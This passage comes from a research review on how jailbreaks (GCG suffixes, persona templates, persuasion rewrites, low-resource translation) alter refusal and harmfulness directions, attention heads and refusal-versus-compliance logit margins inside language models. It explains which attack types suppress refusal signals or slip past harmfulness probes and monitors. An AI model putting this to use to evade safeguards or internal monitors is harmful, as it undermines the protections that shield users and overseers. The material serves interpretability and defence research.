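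| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

A larger push was associated with more success in every model. After a suffix is added, the state's dot product equals the starting value minus the push, so the signs in the first two columns are consistent with the idea that a jailbreak tends to succeed when the final value is low enough.

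The orthogonal shift is less consistent. On its own, it was positively related to success in all four models, but the relationship became negative in two of them when the other measures were included. Much of its apparent effect probably came from its association with the push. The fall in cosine that Arditi and colleagues found therefore probably reflects a real loss along the refusal direction, at least for suffixes like these.

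The relationship is much weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where the measures explain only 19% of the variation. It was also weak when Ball and colleagues changed the starting dot product by rewording prompts. Prompts whose dot product rose tended to become harder to jailbreak, but the correlation was only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama-3.2.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a check that doesn't depend on a single direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An adversarial suffix suppressed refusal-related features in both models tested, at a rate of 0.72 in the Gemma model but only 0.35 in the Llama model.

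### Attacks without a suffix

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B by three other kinds of attack. They calculated the refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and compared projections at layer 27 of 32.

Persona prompts from the "Do Anything Now" family and prompts from CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, had low projections on the refusal direction. PAIR's reworded requests did not lower this projection, but the model complied anyway. They instead had low projections on a second direction, which Chua and colleagues associate with harmfulness. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

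A jailbreak can therefore succeed without a low refusal projection, at least as measured at this layer. The result may depend on the layer. Arditi and colleagues would have excluded layer 27 because it is past the first 80% of the network. A direction from that depth may partly track words that open a refusal, such as "I", which can also open a compliant reply written in character. Chua and colleagues report that the pattern holds at neighbouring depths, but they chose the range where the refusal and harmfulness directions were most distinct.

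### Choosing the layer and position

The best layer and position differ even between models of about the same size. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used layer 16 and the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B, but layer 11 and the fifth token from the end (the marker that closes the user's message) for Llama-3.1-8B.

"The last token" can also mean different things. Qwen3-8B can reason before it answers, but Epifantsev and colleagues switched this off. The chat template then inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn, so the last prompt token comes after it. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, the last token is the line break after the word "assistant".

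The token position affects the refusal direction as well as the hidden state projected onto it. Chua and colleagues used the same prompts to calculate one direction at the last token of the request and another in the template tokens after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Projecting a hidden state from one position onto the direction from the other could therefore give a sensible reading at layer 12 but a meaningless one at layer 27.

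To graph projections across layers, Arditi and colleagues compared the hidden states at every layer with one fixed direction, while Epifantsev and colleagues calculated a new direction for each layer. With a fixed direction, a low value in an early layer may only mean that the model represents refusal differently there. The values may describe different features at different layers if the direction is recalculated each time.

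When a reasoning model writes out its reasoning, the end of the prompt may be too early to measure refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They measured refusal by converting hidden states into scores for refusing and complying words, not by projecting them onto a refusal direction. The MLP blocks added little evidence of refusal a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. Just before the visible answer, their contribution rose to a median of 16.76, close to the 13.94 they added there with reasoning switched off. For these models, the projection is worth measuring at the start of the answer as well.

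### Harmful content or actual refusal?

Arditi and colleagues divided prompts into two classes by content, harmful or harmless. Epifantsev and colleagues divided prompts from the BeaverTails dataset by whether the model refused them. The two methods classify prompts differently when a model answers some harmful prompts or refuses some harmless ones.

Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 when the topic is harmful, and the second is 1 when the model is about to refuse. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0), refused harmful prompts at (1, 1), and answered harmful prompts at (1, 0). If the model refuses 90% of harmful prompts, the average harmful prompt is at (1, 0.9), so the content-based direction points along (1, 0.9). A successful jailbreak at (1, 0) then has a rescaled position of 0.55.

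If the researcher instead compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmful prompts, the direction is (0, 1) and the same jailbreak is at position 0. The first measurement makes the jailbreak look half-suppressed, while the second makes refusal look absent.

In real mixed datasets, the refused prompts are usually more harmful than the answered ones, so a direction based on outcomes still carries some information about content.

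A refusal direction can be stable and still partly measure topic. *AnchorRep* (2026) recalculated a refusal direction for Llama-3-8B under different conditions. The standard version used only 15 harmful prompts and ten refusal templates, yet directions from different random seeds had an average cosine of 0.995 with one another. Changing only the number of prompts, the number of templates or the wording of the templates kept the cosine with the standard direction at 0.94 or above. The lowest cosine between any two versions was 0.85, when one version used only three templates with alternative wording. Random variation in the sample therefore seems to have little effect here. But if all the samples share the same difference in topic, that difference will affect the direction every time it is recalculated.

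### How answer format affects refusal

Epifantsev and colleagues found that the refusal reading can fall without any adversarial text. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version by removing the answer options and rewording the 830 questions that referred to them.

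Llama-3.1-8B replied to each open-ended question ten times and refused in about 10% of its replies. In the multiple-choice version, the system prompt told the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. The model's top-scoring token was almost always a letter, even for questions it had refused in most open-ended runs. It also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions it never refused.

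The refusal reading also changed. The table shows Llama's cosines with the refusal direction at layer 11 and where each falls on a scale from the benign control (0%) to the harmful reference (100%).

| Prompts | Cosine | Position between the references |
|---|---|---|
| Benign control | about 0.03 | 0% |
| Multiple-choice version of usually refused questions | 0.035 to 0.038 | 2% to 3% |
| Open-ended version of usually refused questions | 0.11 to 0.12 | 26% to 29% |
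| Harmful reference | about 0.34 | 100% |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as roughly a threefold suppression, but they get that ratio by taking a cosine of zero to mean no refusal. If the benign control is the baseline instead, the open-ended reading is at least ten times the multiple-choice one. The exact ratio is uncertain because the multiple-choice cosines are so close to the control that rounding changes the ratio a lot.

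The open-ended questions were also only about a quarter of the way to the harmful reference, even though the model refused them more than half the time. The direction came from BeaverTails, whose prompts may differ from technical questions about biology or chemistry. A cutoff chosen on one dataset could therefore miss most refusals on another.

To find out which part of the format mattered, Epifantsev and colleagues tested 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They kept the question and options the same and varied the instructions. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which was how 99.5% of the open-ended refusals and 1.7% of the other open-ended replies began.

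When the prompt included a sentence explaining that the question was multiple choice, the probability of refusal was between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply only with a letter lowered it to about 0.05. Three different wordings had similar effects, and moving the instruction between the system prompt and the user's message made no clear difference. The options alone therefore don't explain the loss of refusal.

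Part of this fall is unavoidable, since an instruction to begin with A, B, C or D makes "I" less likely for any question. The cosines are less closely tied to the first word of the reply, but they compare the full multiple-choice prompt with the open-ended one, so they can't isolate the effect of the letter-only instruction.

The evidence from Qwen3-8B is much weaker. The model refused only 1.3% of the questions in the open-ended version, so the comparison uses only 40 refused questions that it answered correctly as multiple choice and 27 that it answered incorrectly. The cosines differed in the same direction as Llama's, but all were close to zero. Epifantsev and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

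Many jailbreak wrappers also specify the form of the reply, such as computer code or a fixed opening. That instruction alone could lower the projection. To check, a researcher can give the model the same harmful request with only the formatting instruction and compare the projection with that of the full jailbreak.

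## Harmfulness, refusal and the limits of a single direction

Suppose a jailbreak lowers the projection on the refusal direction, and the controls rule out length and format as the cause. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may represent the harm as clearly as before and still not refuse. A monitor that detects the model's internal representation of harm could catch the jailbreak in the second case but not in the first.

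### Why harmful and harmless prompts are not enough

A model might refuse 98 of 100 harmful prompts and one of 100 harmless prompts. As in the earlier example, the two entries of a hidden state stand for harm and refusal. The harmful mean is (1, 0.98) and the harmless mean is (0, 0.01), so the direction between them is (1, 0.97). Grouping the same 200 prompts by whether the model refused them gives the direction (0.97, 1). The cosine between the two directions is above 0.999, so relabelling the prompts by outcome makes almost no difference.

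Three quite different states then have a rescaled position of about 0.5:

- (1, 0), where the model represents the harm and doesn't refuse;
- (0.5, 0.5), where both signals have halved;
- (0, 1), where the model refuses without representing any harm.

If the refusal entry is three times as large, the state with harm and no refusal scores about 0.1, and a state with neither scores about 0. In noisy real data, both scores would look low.

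Researchers can separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal only by using harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, because harmfulness and refusal coincide on all other prompts.

### One direction for harm and another for refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such prompts for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's message and at the last template token (positions 12 and 17 in the lock example).

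The template tokens matter for refusal. When Zhao and colleagues deleted them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2.

At each layer and position, they calculated one mean for refused harmful prompts and one for answered harmless prompts. They then scored the test prompts by which mean was closer:

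$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

At the end of the user's message, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. On average, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last template token, the states grouped instead by whether the model refused, although in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers.

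The refused harmless requests and some of the answered ones came from XSTest. Similar wording could explain why the two groups were close at the end of the message, but not why the refused requests were on the other side a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the message and a refusal direction at the last template token. When added to the hidden states for harmless requests, the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. The fact that a direction causes refusal therefore doesn't show whether it represents harmfulness or refusal.

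To tell them apart, they wrote a prompt that reverses the usual link between harm and words of refusal. It states the user's request, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table gives the results for Qwen2.

| Instruction | Change to the hidden states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
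| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement in both cases, and the refusal direction does not. The third row is weak evidence, because the answer was already "No". But subtracting the refusal direction on harmless instructions tended to produce "Certainly", so the direction may mainly control which kind of word opens the reply.

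The comparison is not quite even because the two interventions differ in location as well as direction. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had little effect there, so they added it to every token, including those in the template.

### Which jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal in place?

Zhao and colleagues averaged the score at the end of the message over all layers and treated any positive value as "harmful". They applied this rule to three kinds of successful jailbreaks: GCG suffixes, templates such as personas, and persuasion, which rewrites the request as a reasonable-sounding appeal. The table shows the percentage of prompts with a positive score.

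| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix jailbreaks | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Successful template jailbreaks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Successful persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0.0 | 21.5 | 8.4 |

The suffixes almost never moved the score to the harmless side, even though the model complied. Persuasive rewrites did so fairly often. A persuasive rewrite may present a request for an attack plan as a lesson in defence, and the new text may be less explicit about harm, so a score on the harmless side is not necessarily a mistake by the model.

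The evidence that models recognise harm and comply anyway is much stronger for Llama-2 than for the two newer models. Little more than half of the plain harmful requests that the newer models answered had a positive score. Some of these requests may be borderline cases that the model and the dataset classify differently.

The test also has no harmless requests in the same wrappers, so an odd suffix might raise the score by itself.

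### Evidence that jailbreaks weaken harmfulness

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They used 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, and focused on four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B).

They summarised each type of jailbreak *j* as a jailbreak vector, the average change it causes in the hidden state at the last instruction token in a middle layer:

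$$v_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{\text{with jailbreak } j} - h_i^{\text{plain}}\big)$$

The vectors for different jailbreaks were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. Subtracting one jailbreak's vector usually stopped the others too, including when the vector came from unreadable GCG suffixes and the other jailbreak was a readable template.

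They also calculated a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with nearly the same wording. In all four models except MPT-7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from it. The cosine similarity between the harmfulness vector and the hidden states at the end of the instruction was also lower when the prompt contained a jailbreak, with the smallest change in MPT-7B.

To test how much this component matters, they removed it from each jailbreak vector and tried to stop the jailbreaks with the remainder. All the test jailbreaks had succeeded beforehand, so the starting success rate was 100%.

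| Model | Success after subtracting the full vector | After subtracting the vector without its harmfulness component | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

The random vector is an important control because it stops a fifth to nearly half of the jailbreaks just by disturbing the model. In the Vicuna models, the vector without its harmfulness component does only moderately better than the random vector. In MPT-7B, it works almost as well as the full vector, so something other than the harmfulness component must stop the jailbreaks there.

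Jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness reading more were not always more successful. Two of the largest falls came from hiding the request among unrelated tasks and from asking for the answer within a set of poems. On Qwen1.5-14B, the poem prompt succeeded only about 30% of the time, while an "evil confidant" persona lowered the reading less but succeeded about 96% of the time.

### Do the two studies conflict?

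The two studies probably conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they may have measured different things. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery say they read the last instruction token, but Zhao and colleagues class an earlier version of that work among the studies that read the last template token. If that is right, much of what Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery call harmfulness would count as refusal for Zhao and colleagues.

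Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested their harmfulness vector by adding it to harmless questions, and the models refused. Adding either of Zhao and colleagues' directions can also cause refusal, so this test doesn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Ball and colleagues also recalculated the vector by averaging over every token in the prompt, which should capture more about the request itself. The jailbreaks still lowered the reading, though by less in every model except MPT-7B. Some of the original drop may therefore have come from refusal, but probably not all of it.

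Another difference is that one study tests whether a jailbreak lowers the harmfulness score, while the other tests whether the score stays positive. A drop from 0.5 to 0.2 is a 60% decrease, but the prompt still counts as harmful, so the two studies could describe the same prompt differently and both be correct.

The effect also depends on the type of attack. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest losses of harmfulness with persuasion, which rewrites the request. Chua and colleagues' results, described earlier, are consistent with this. PAIR, which also rewrites requests, lowered the harmfulness projection but left the refusal projection unchanged. Most of the jailbreaks in Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's study keep the request intact inside a template, so Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a larger effect on refusal. Measuring both directions at both positions for the study's 26 jailbreaks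 would test this.

### Translation can break either step

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests and 385 closely matched harmless ones into 17 other languages, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. On Llama, the attack success rate of plain translations was about 8% in widely used languages and over 70% in languages with less training data.

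They trained a separate harmfulness probe for each language. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, the probes had AUCs of at least 0.85 from early layers onward, even in conditions where the model often complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the late layers. The model may therefore fail to convert a harm signal into refusal in the moderate-data languages, but lose the signal itself in Yoruba and Zulu.

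Ifebi and colleagues' probes read the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly information about refusal. That token can still carry information about harm, because a probe can detect a weak feature that hardly affects the distance between group means. But a probe trained on Turkish prompts shows only that the hidden states contain the information. The model may represent harm in Turkish along a direction that doesn't affect the rest of its refusal process. Ifebi and colleagues give a similar explanation.

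Their success rates may also be too high, because a model that misunderstood a Yoruba request and wrote something irrelevant would count as jailbroken.

### Attention heads that stay active under attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, the study of attention heads described earlier, also finds safety-related signals in successful jailbreaks. Yin, Han and Li started with about 10,000 attacks and kept only those that succeeded on a request the model otherwise refused. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

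They compared each head's contributions to the refusal direction on benign, harmful and jailbroken prompts, using the overlap between the distributions:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The overlap is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. Yin, Han and Li selected the heads whose overlap between harmful and benign prompts was below 0.5, then checked whether an attack changed how those heads behaved on harmful prompts.

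In the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, 118 of the 416 heads distinguished harmful from benign prompts. Attacks weakened or strengthened 38 of these, as described earlier, but the other 80 responded roughly as they did to a plain harmful request. In the first 15 layers of Llama-2-7B, 43 of 82 such heads were similarly stable.

The overall signal was weaker, though. The average size of the heads' contributions in the middle layers fell to 56% of its original level in Llama-2 (from 0.397 to 0.222) and to 72% in Llama-3 (from 0.0086 to 0.0062). These averages ignore the sign of each contribution, so a head that now works against refusal counts as much as one that works towards it.

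Yin, Han and Li call the signal that remains "robust harmful features", but they measured it along a refusal direction. The heads that strengthened may also be detecting an attack's style, since they respond mainly to the jailbreak wrapper. The 80 stable heads are better evidence that a harm signal survives.

A detector that combined the internal components that best separated harmful from benign prompts did well on ten public datasets without any training. For Qwen-7B, its average F1 score was 0.860, compared with 0.506 when the model's own refusals were used to classify prompts. The model's hidden activity therefore contains information about harm that its replies don't reflect, but the detector can't show whether that information comes from the request or the jailbreak wrapper around it.

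### How many refusal directions are there?

So far, this report has described refusal as a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some involved harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others involved incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person.

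In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Each direction was estimated from 32 prompts per class. Estimates from samples this small can differ by chance, so a moderate cosine doesn't establish that the underlying directions are distinct.

In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They trained probes on two kinds of unsafe instruction for household robots: openly harmful ones and innocent-sounding ones, such as microwaving an egg. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' weight vectors were 76° apart. When they split the same unsafe instructions at random, the angle still averaged 60° (a cosine of 0.5).

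Differences in means are often less noisy than probe weights, so this baseline doesn't apply directly to Joad and colleagues' results. Their directions for harmful content were also closer to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The grouping also helps explain an apparent disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, who found that refusal directions for different categories of harm were very similar. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the others. All of Zhao and colleagues' categories involved harmful content, whereas Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to harm.

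Although the directions differ, adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unmodified model refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless prompts. On Gemma, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% for both types of prompt. The style of the refusal varied with the direction. For example, the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion, and the one for questions that treat the model as a person led the model to stress that it isn't human.

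Differences are hard to see when results are this close to 100%. At lower strengths, the directions for refusals unrelated to harm took effect somewhat more gradually. On Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete questions left both refusal rates near 50% even at the strength used for the main comparison.

### How different directions can have the same effect

Suppose every refusal has a shared component plus a detail specific to its type. With the shared component as the first entry, two refusal directions might be

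$$r_A = \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_B = \frac{(1, 0, 1)}{\sqrt 2}$$

Suppose two directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), each scaled to unit length. Their cosine is 0.5, so they look quite different, but adding 10 units of either raises the first entry by about 7.1. If the model refuses whenever that entry exceeds 3, both directions cause refusal, and the second and third entries affect only the style of the refusal.

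Removing a direction has less uniform effects. If a type-A refusal is at (8, 8, 0) and a type-B refusal is at (8, 0, 8), removing $r_A$ moves the first to (0, 0, 0) and the second to (4, −4, 8). The second's shared component is 4, still above 3, so the model continues to refuse type B.

Joad and colleagues found a similar difference. Removing a single category's direction reversed at most 14.1% of refusals on Gemma, but removing one direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. A mixture should also work better in the example, because the details specific to each type largely average out. With 11 types built in the same way, the average direction would have a cosine of 0.96 with the shared component, compared with 0.71 for a single type.

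They also used sparse autoencoders to find the shared part more directly. A small set of refusal-related features recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe refusal using concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a set of directions, with no negative weights, such as $2r_A + 0.5r_B$. Every such sum in the example has a positive shared component, so adding enough of it will cause refusal. A cone can therefore contain many directions that each control refusal, and finding one doesn't mean it's the only one.

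Wollschläger and colleagues also report directions that act independently, which a single shared component can't explain. Later layers might trigger refusal when any one of several separate signals is strong enough. Adding a direction can't distinguish this explanation from a shared component, since the model would refuse in both cases.

Harmfulness isn't a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other categories. They also tried to change Qwen2's answer on hate and violence requests from "Certainly" to "No" by subtracting different harmfulness directions. Subtracting the category's own direction worked every time, but subtracting the one for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time. A low harmfulness reading may therefore just mean that the reference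 prompts didn't cover the kind of harm being tested.

### Reading two directions at two positions

A study of jailbreaks should report at least a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each measured at the end of the user's message and at the last template token. These four readings would show whether a result depends on the direction, the position or both. The harmfulness direction requires reference prompts from the same risk category as the test requests. The refusal direction is best calculated from refused and answered prompts that are equally harmful.

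A jailbreak suffix comes after the harmful request, so a harmfulness reading taken at the end of the request is the same with or without the suffix. To show whether the harm signal survived the attack, the reading has to be taken at the end of the suffix or later.

The next table interprets the harmfulness reading at the end of the message together with the refusal reading at the last template token.

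| Harmfulness | Refusal | Likely interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model represents the harm and is preparing to refuse. | A plain harmful request |
| High | Low | The model represents the harm, but refusal was not triggered or the jailbreak suppressed it. | Most successful suffix jailbreaks in Zhao and colleagues' study |
| Low | High | The model is preparing to refuse for a reason other than harm, or because of alarming wording. | A refused XSTest question, or an incomplete request |
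| Low | Low | The model treats the request as harmless, or the reference prompts don't cover this type of harm. | An ordinary request, or some persuasion jailbreaks |

These interpretations assume that the directions work for the prompts being tested. That assumption is worth checking on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In Chua and colleagues' study, PAIR jailbreaks fell in the third row, yet the model complied with them.

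The cutoff between high and low also needs justification. Zhao and colleagues used zero because it marks equal similarity to the two reference means, but they note that it may not be the right value for a given model. Nearly half of Qwen2's answered harmful requests fall below zero, so a slightly different cutoff could move many of them from the bottom row of the table to the second.

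## Comparing the logits of refusing and complying tokens

Harmfulness and refusal directions describe a hidden state, but the software picks each token of the reply from the logits. Refusal can therefore be measured directly by comparing the logits of tokens that open refusals with those of tokens that open compliant replies. This method needs no reference prompts or choice of layer, but it does require a list of tokens for each side and a formula for combining their logits, and both choices can change the result.

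### Three formulas for one margin

Let *C* be the complying tokens and *R* the refusing tokens. The logit margin at reply token *t* is

$$S_t = \text{score}_t(C) - \text{score}_t(R)$$

A positive margin favours compliance.

Suppose two refusing tokens have logits of 6 and 1, and two complying tokens both have logits of 4. Three common ways of combining them give different margins.

| Formula | Refusing score | Complying score | Margin |
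|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the logits | 3.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Log of the summed exponentials | 6.01 | 4.69 | −1.31 |
| Highest logit | 6 | 4 | −2 |

The second formula, $\ln \sum_{v \in C} e^{\ell_t(v)} - \ln \sum_{v \in R} e^{\ell_t(v)}$, where $\ell_t(v)$ is the logit of token *v*, gives the log of the ratio between the total probability of the complying tokens and that of the refusing tokens. A margin of −1.31 means that the next token is about 3.7 times as likely to be a refusing token as a complying one. Averaging the logits gives the opposite sign because the second refusing token's low logit pulls down the refusing average, even though such an unlikely token hardly affects what the model writes.

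Park and colleagues average the ten highest logits on each list. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) use only the highest logit on each list and subtract in the opposite order, so a positive value means that the refusing token has the higher logit.

Because the margin is a difference between averages, zero is a poor boundary between refusal and compliance. If "I" has a logit of 20 and nine other refusing tokens have logits of 5, their average is 6.5. Ten complying tokens with logits of 8 then give a margin of +1.5, although "I" is over 160,000 times as likely as any one of them. A similar effect may explain why the average margin before the reply was positive in all 12 combinations of model and attack that Park and colleagues tested. It was +1.45 for the multi-turn attack on Llama, which failed in 57 of 60 attempts.

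Subtracting one score from the other improves prediction. On 11 of the 12 combinations, the refusing and complying averages had a correlation of 0.979, because all logits tend to rise and fall together. Averaged over the reply, the margin predicted success with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusing score alone and 0.518 for the complying score alone.

Averaging over a list also requires the logit of every token on it, but some commercial interfaces return only the top 20 or so. When Park and colleagues simulated this limit on Llama, only 2% to 3% of the refusing tokens were in the top 20, and the resulting margin had almost no correlation with the one calculated from the full lists. A formula that uses only the highest logit from each list should be less affected, as long as at least one token from each is in the top 20.

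### Choosing the tokens

Park and colleagues' refusing list has 26 entries, including "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal". Their complying list has 21, including "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1". A model produces logits for individual tokens, so they split each phrase into tokens and ignore the order. For example, "Step 1" adds "Step" and the digit "1" to the complying list, and "I cannot" adds "I" to the refusing list.

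The same 47 phrases become between 74 and 102 different tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer. The separate totals for the two lists add up to slightly more than the combined total, so at least one token is on both lists, probably "can", from "I can't" and "You can".

"I" is the most troublesome entry because it opens both "I cannot help" and "I can help". Li, Wu and Liu also count it as refusing. That choice would have worked well in the multiple-choice study described earlier, where "I" opened nearly all of Llama's refusals and few of its other replies. A role-play prompt can easily break the pattern by making the model answer in character.

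One remedy is to include the second token. If the model opens with "I" 90% of the time and follows it with "cannot" half the time, it opens with "I cannot" 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). The first-token margin would make refusal look much more likely than that.

Lists can also leave out important words. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that makes replies safer while the model is running. At the first position, the method raised the probability of "However" the most, followed closely by "But". Neither word is on Park and colleagues' lists or Li, Wu and Liu's. A model that redirects the user or gives a partial answer could well start with either word.

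Changing a list can move the margin across zero without changing how it ranks attempts. On 60 multi-turn attempts against Llama, Park and colleagues' average margin over the reply was −1.44 with the original lists and +0.52 with a longer complying list. The AUC barely changed, from 0.971 to 0.964, though the sample contained few successes. This shift is a problem for studies that interpret the margin's sign, but not for those that only rank attempts.

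Both sets of lists are in English. A model replying in Spanish might refuse with "Lo siento" ("I'm sorry") or comply with "Lo primero es" ("The first thing is"), and the lists contain neither phrase. Translating the lists is not enough, because both phrases begin with "Lo". A researcher also has to check how the model opens its refusals in each language and how its tokenizer splits those openings.

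### Why the first tokens matter so much

The case for measuring the first few tokens comes largely from Qi and colleagues' 2024 work on shallow safety training, which found that aligned and base models differed mainly at the start of a reply. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v) \ln \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

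Here *p*(*v*) is the probability a model gives token *v*. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If one model gives them 0.5 and 0.5 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only about 0.02.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People rarely write example replies that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

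*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why training mostly adjusts the early tokens that start a refusal. It assumes that language models tend to continue a text the way it began. Under this assumption, changing the model's weights has little effect on late tokens.

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) models a reply as coming from either a safe mode or a harmful mode. Suppose the harmful mode has a prior probability of 5%, and "Sure" opens 80% of harmful replies and 1% of safe ones. Opening with "Sure" then raises the probability of the harmful mode from 5% to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0095), or about 81%.

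Their model assumes that safe replies open with a refusal, so it explains how the first tokens could be decisive but isn't evidence that they are. It also suggests training on replies that start out harmful and then become safe, so that a harmful opening no longer rules out a safe reply. Qi and colleagues tried this and found that it often made models more robust.

Li, Wu and Liu more recently found that training has a large effect on the logits at the first token. On 50 harmful requests, the highest refusing logit exceeded the highest complying logit by an average of 1.6 to 2.6 in three base models and 9.0 to 15.7 in their instruction-tuned versions. This measurement doesn't test whether training also changed later tokens.

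Newer training methods can spread the effect over more tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) keeps a reasoning model's divergence from the base model high throughout the reasoning and answer on safety data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before it answers. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. For such a model, the margin is worth measuring at the decision token, because the first token only begins the assessment.

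These are results for the papers' own methods, and *ShallowDefend* still describes current safety training as shallow. The first-token margin may therefore remain useful for many models, but researchers have to check its accuracy for each one.

### How good is the first token as a proxy?

Li, Wu and Liu tested how well the first-token margin predicted refusal in four models on 100 harmful requests. The pooled AUC was 0.84, but AUCs for individual models ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The models never refused when complying tokens led, and they refused 94% of the time when refusing tokens led by more than 20.

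An attack altered requests until complying tokens had higher logits than refusing tokens. A judge model found harmful content in 48% of the 167 replies to these requests, so a complying first token often did not lead to a successful jailbreak.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, compared the first word of a model's reply to each successful jailbreak with the first word of its refusal of the plain request. The words matched in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 pairs for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%).

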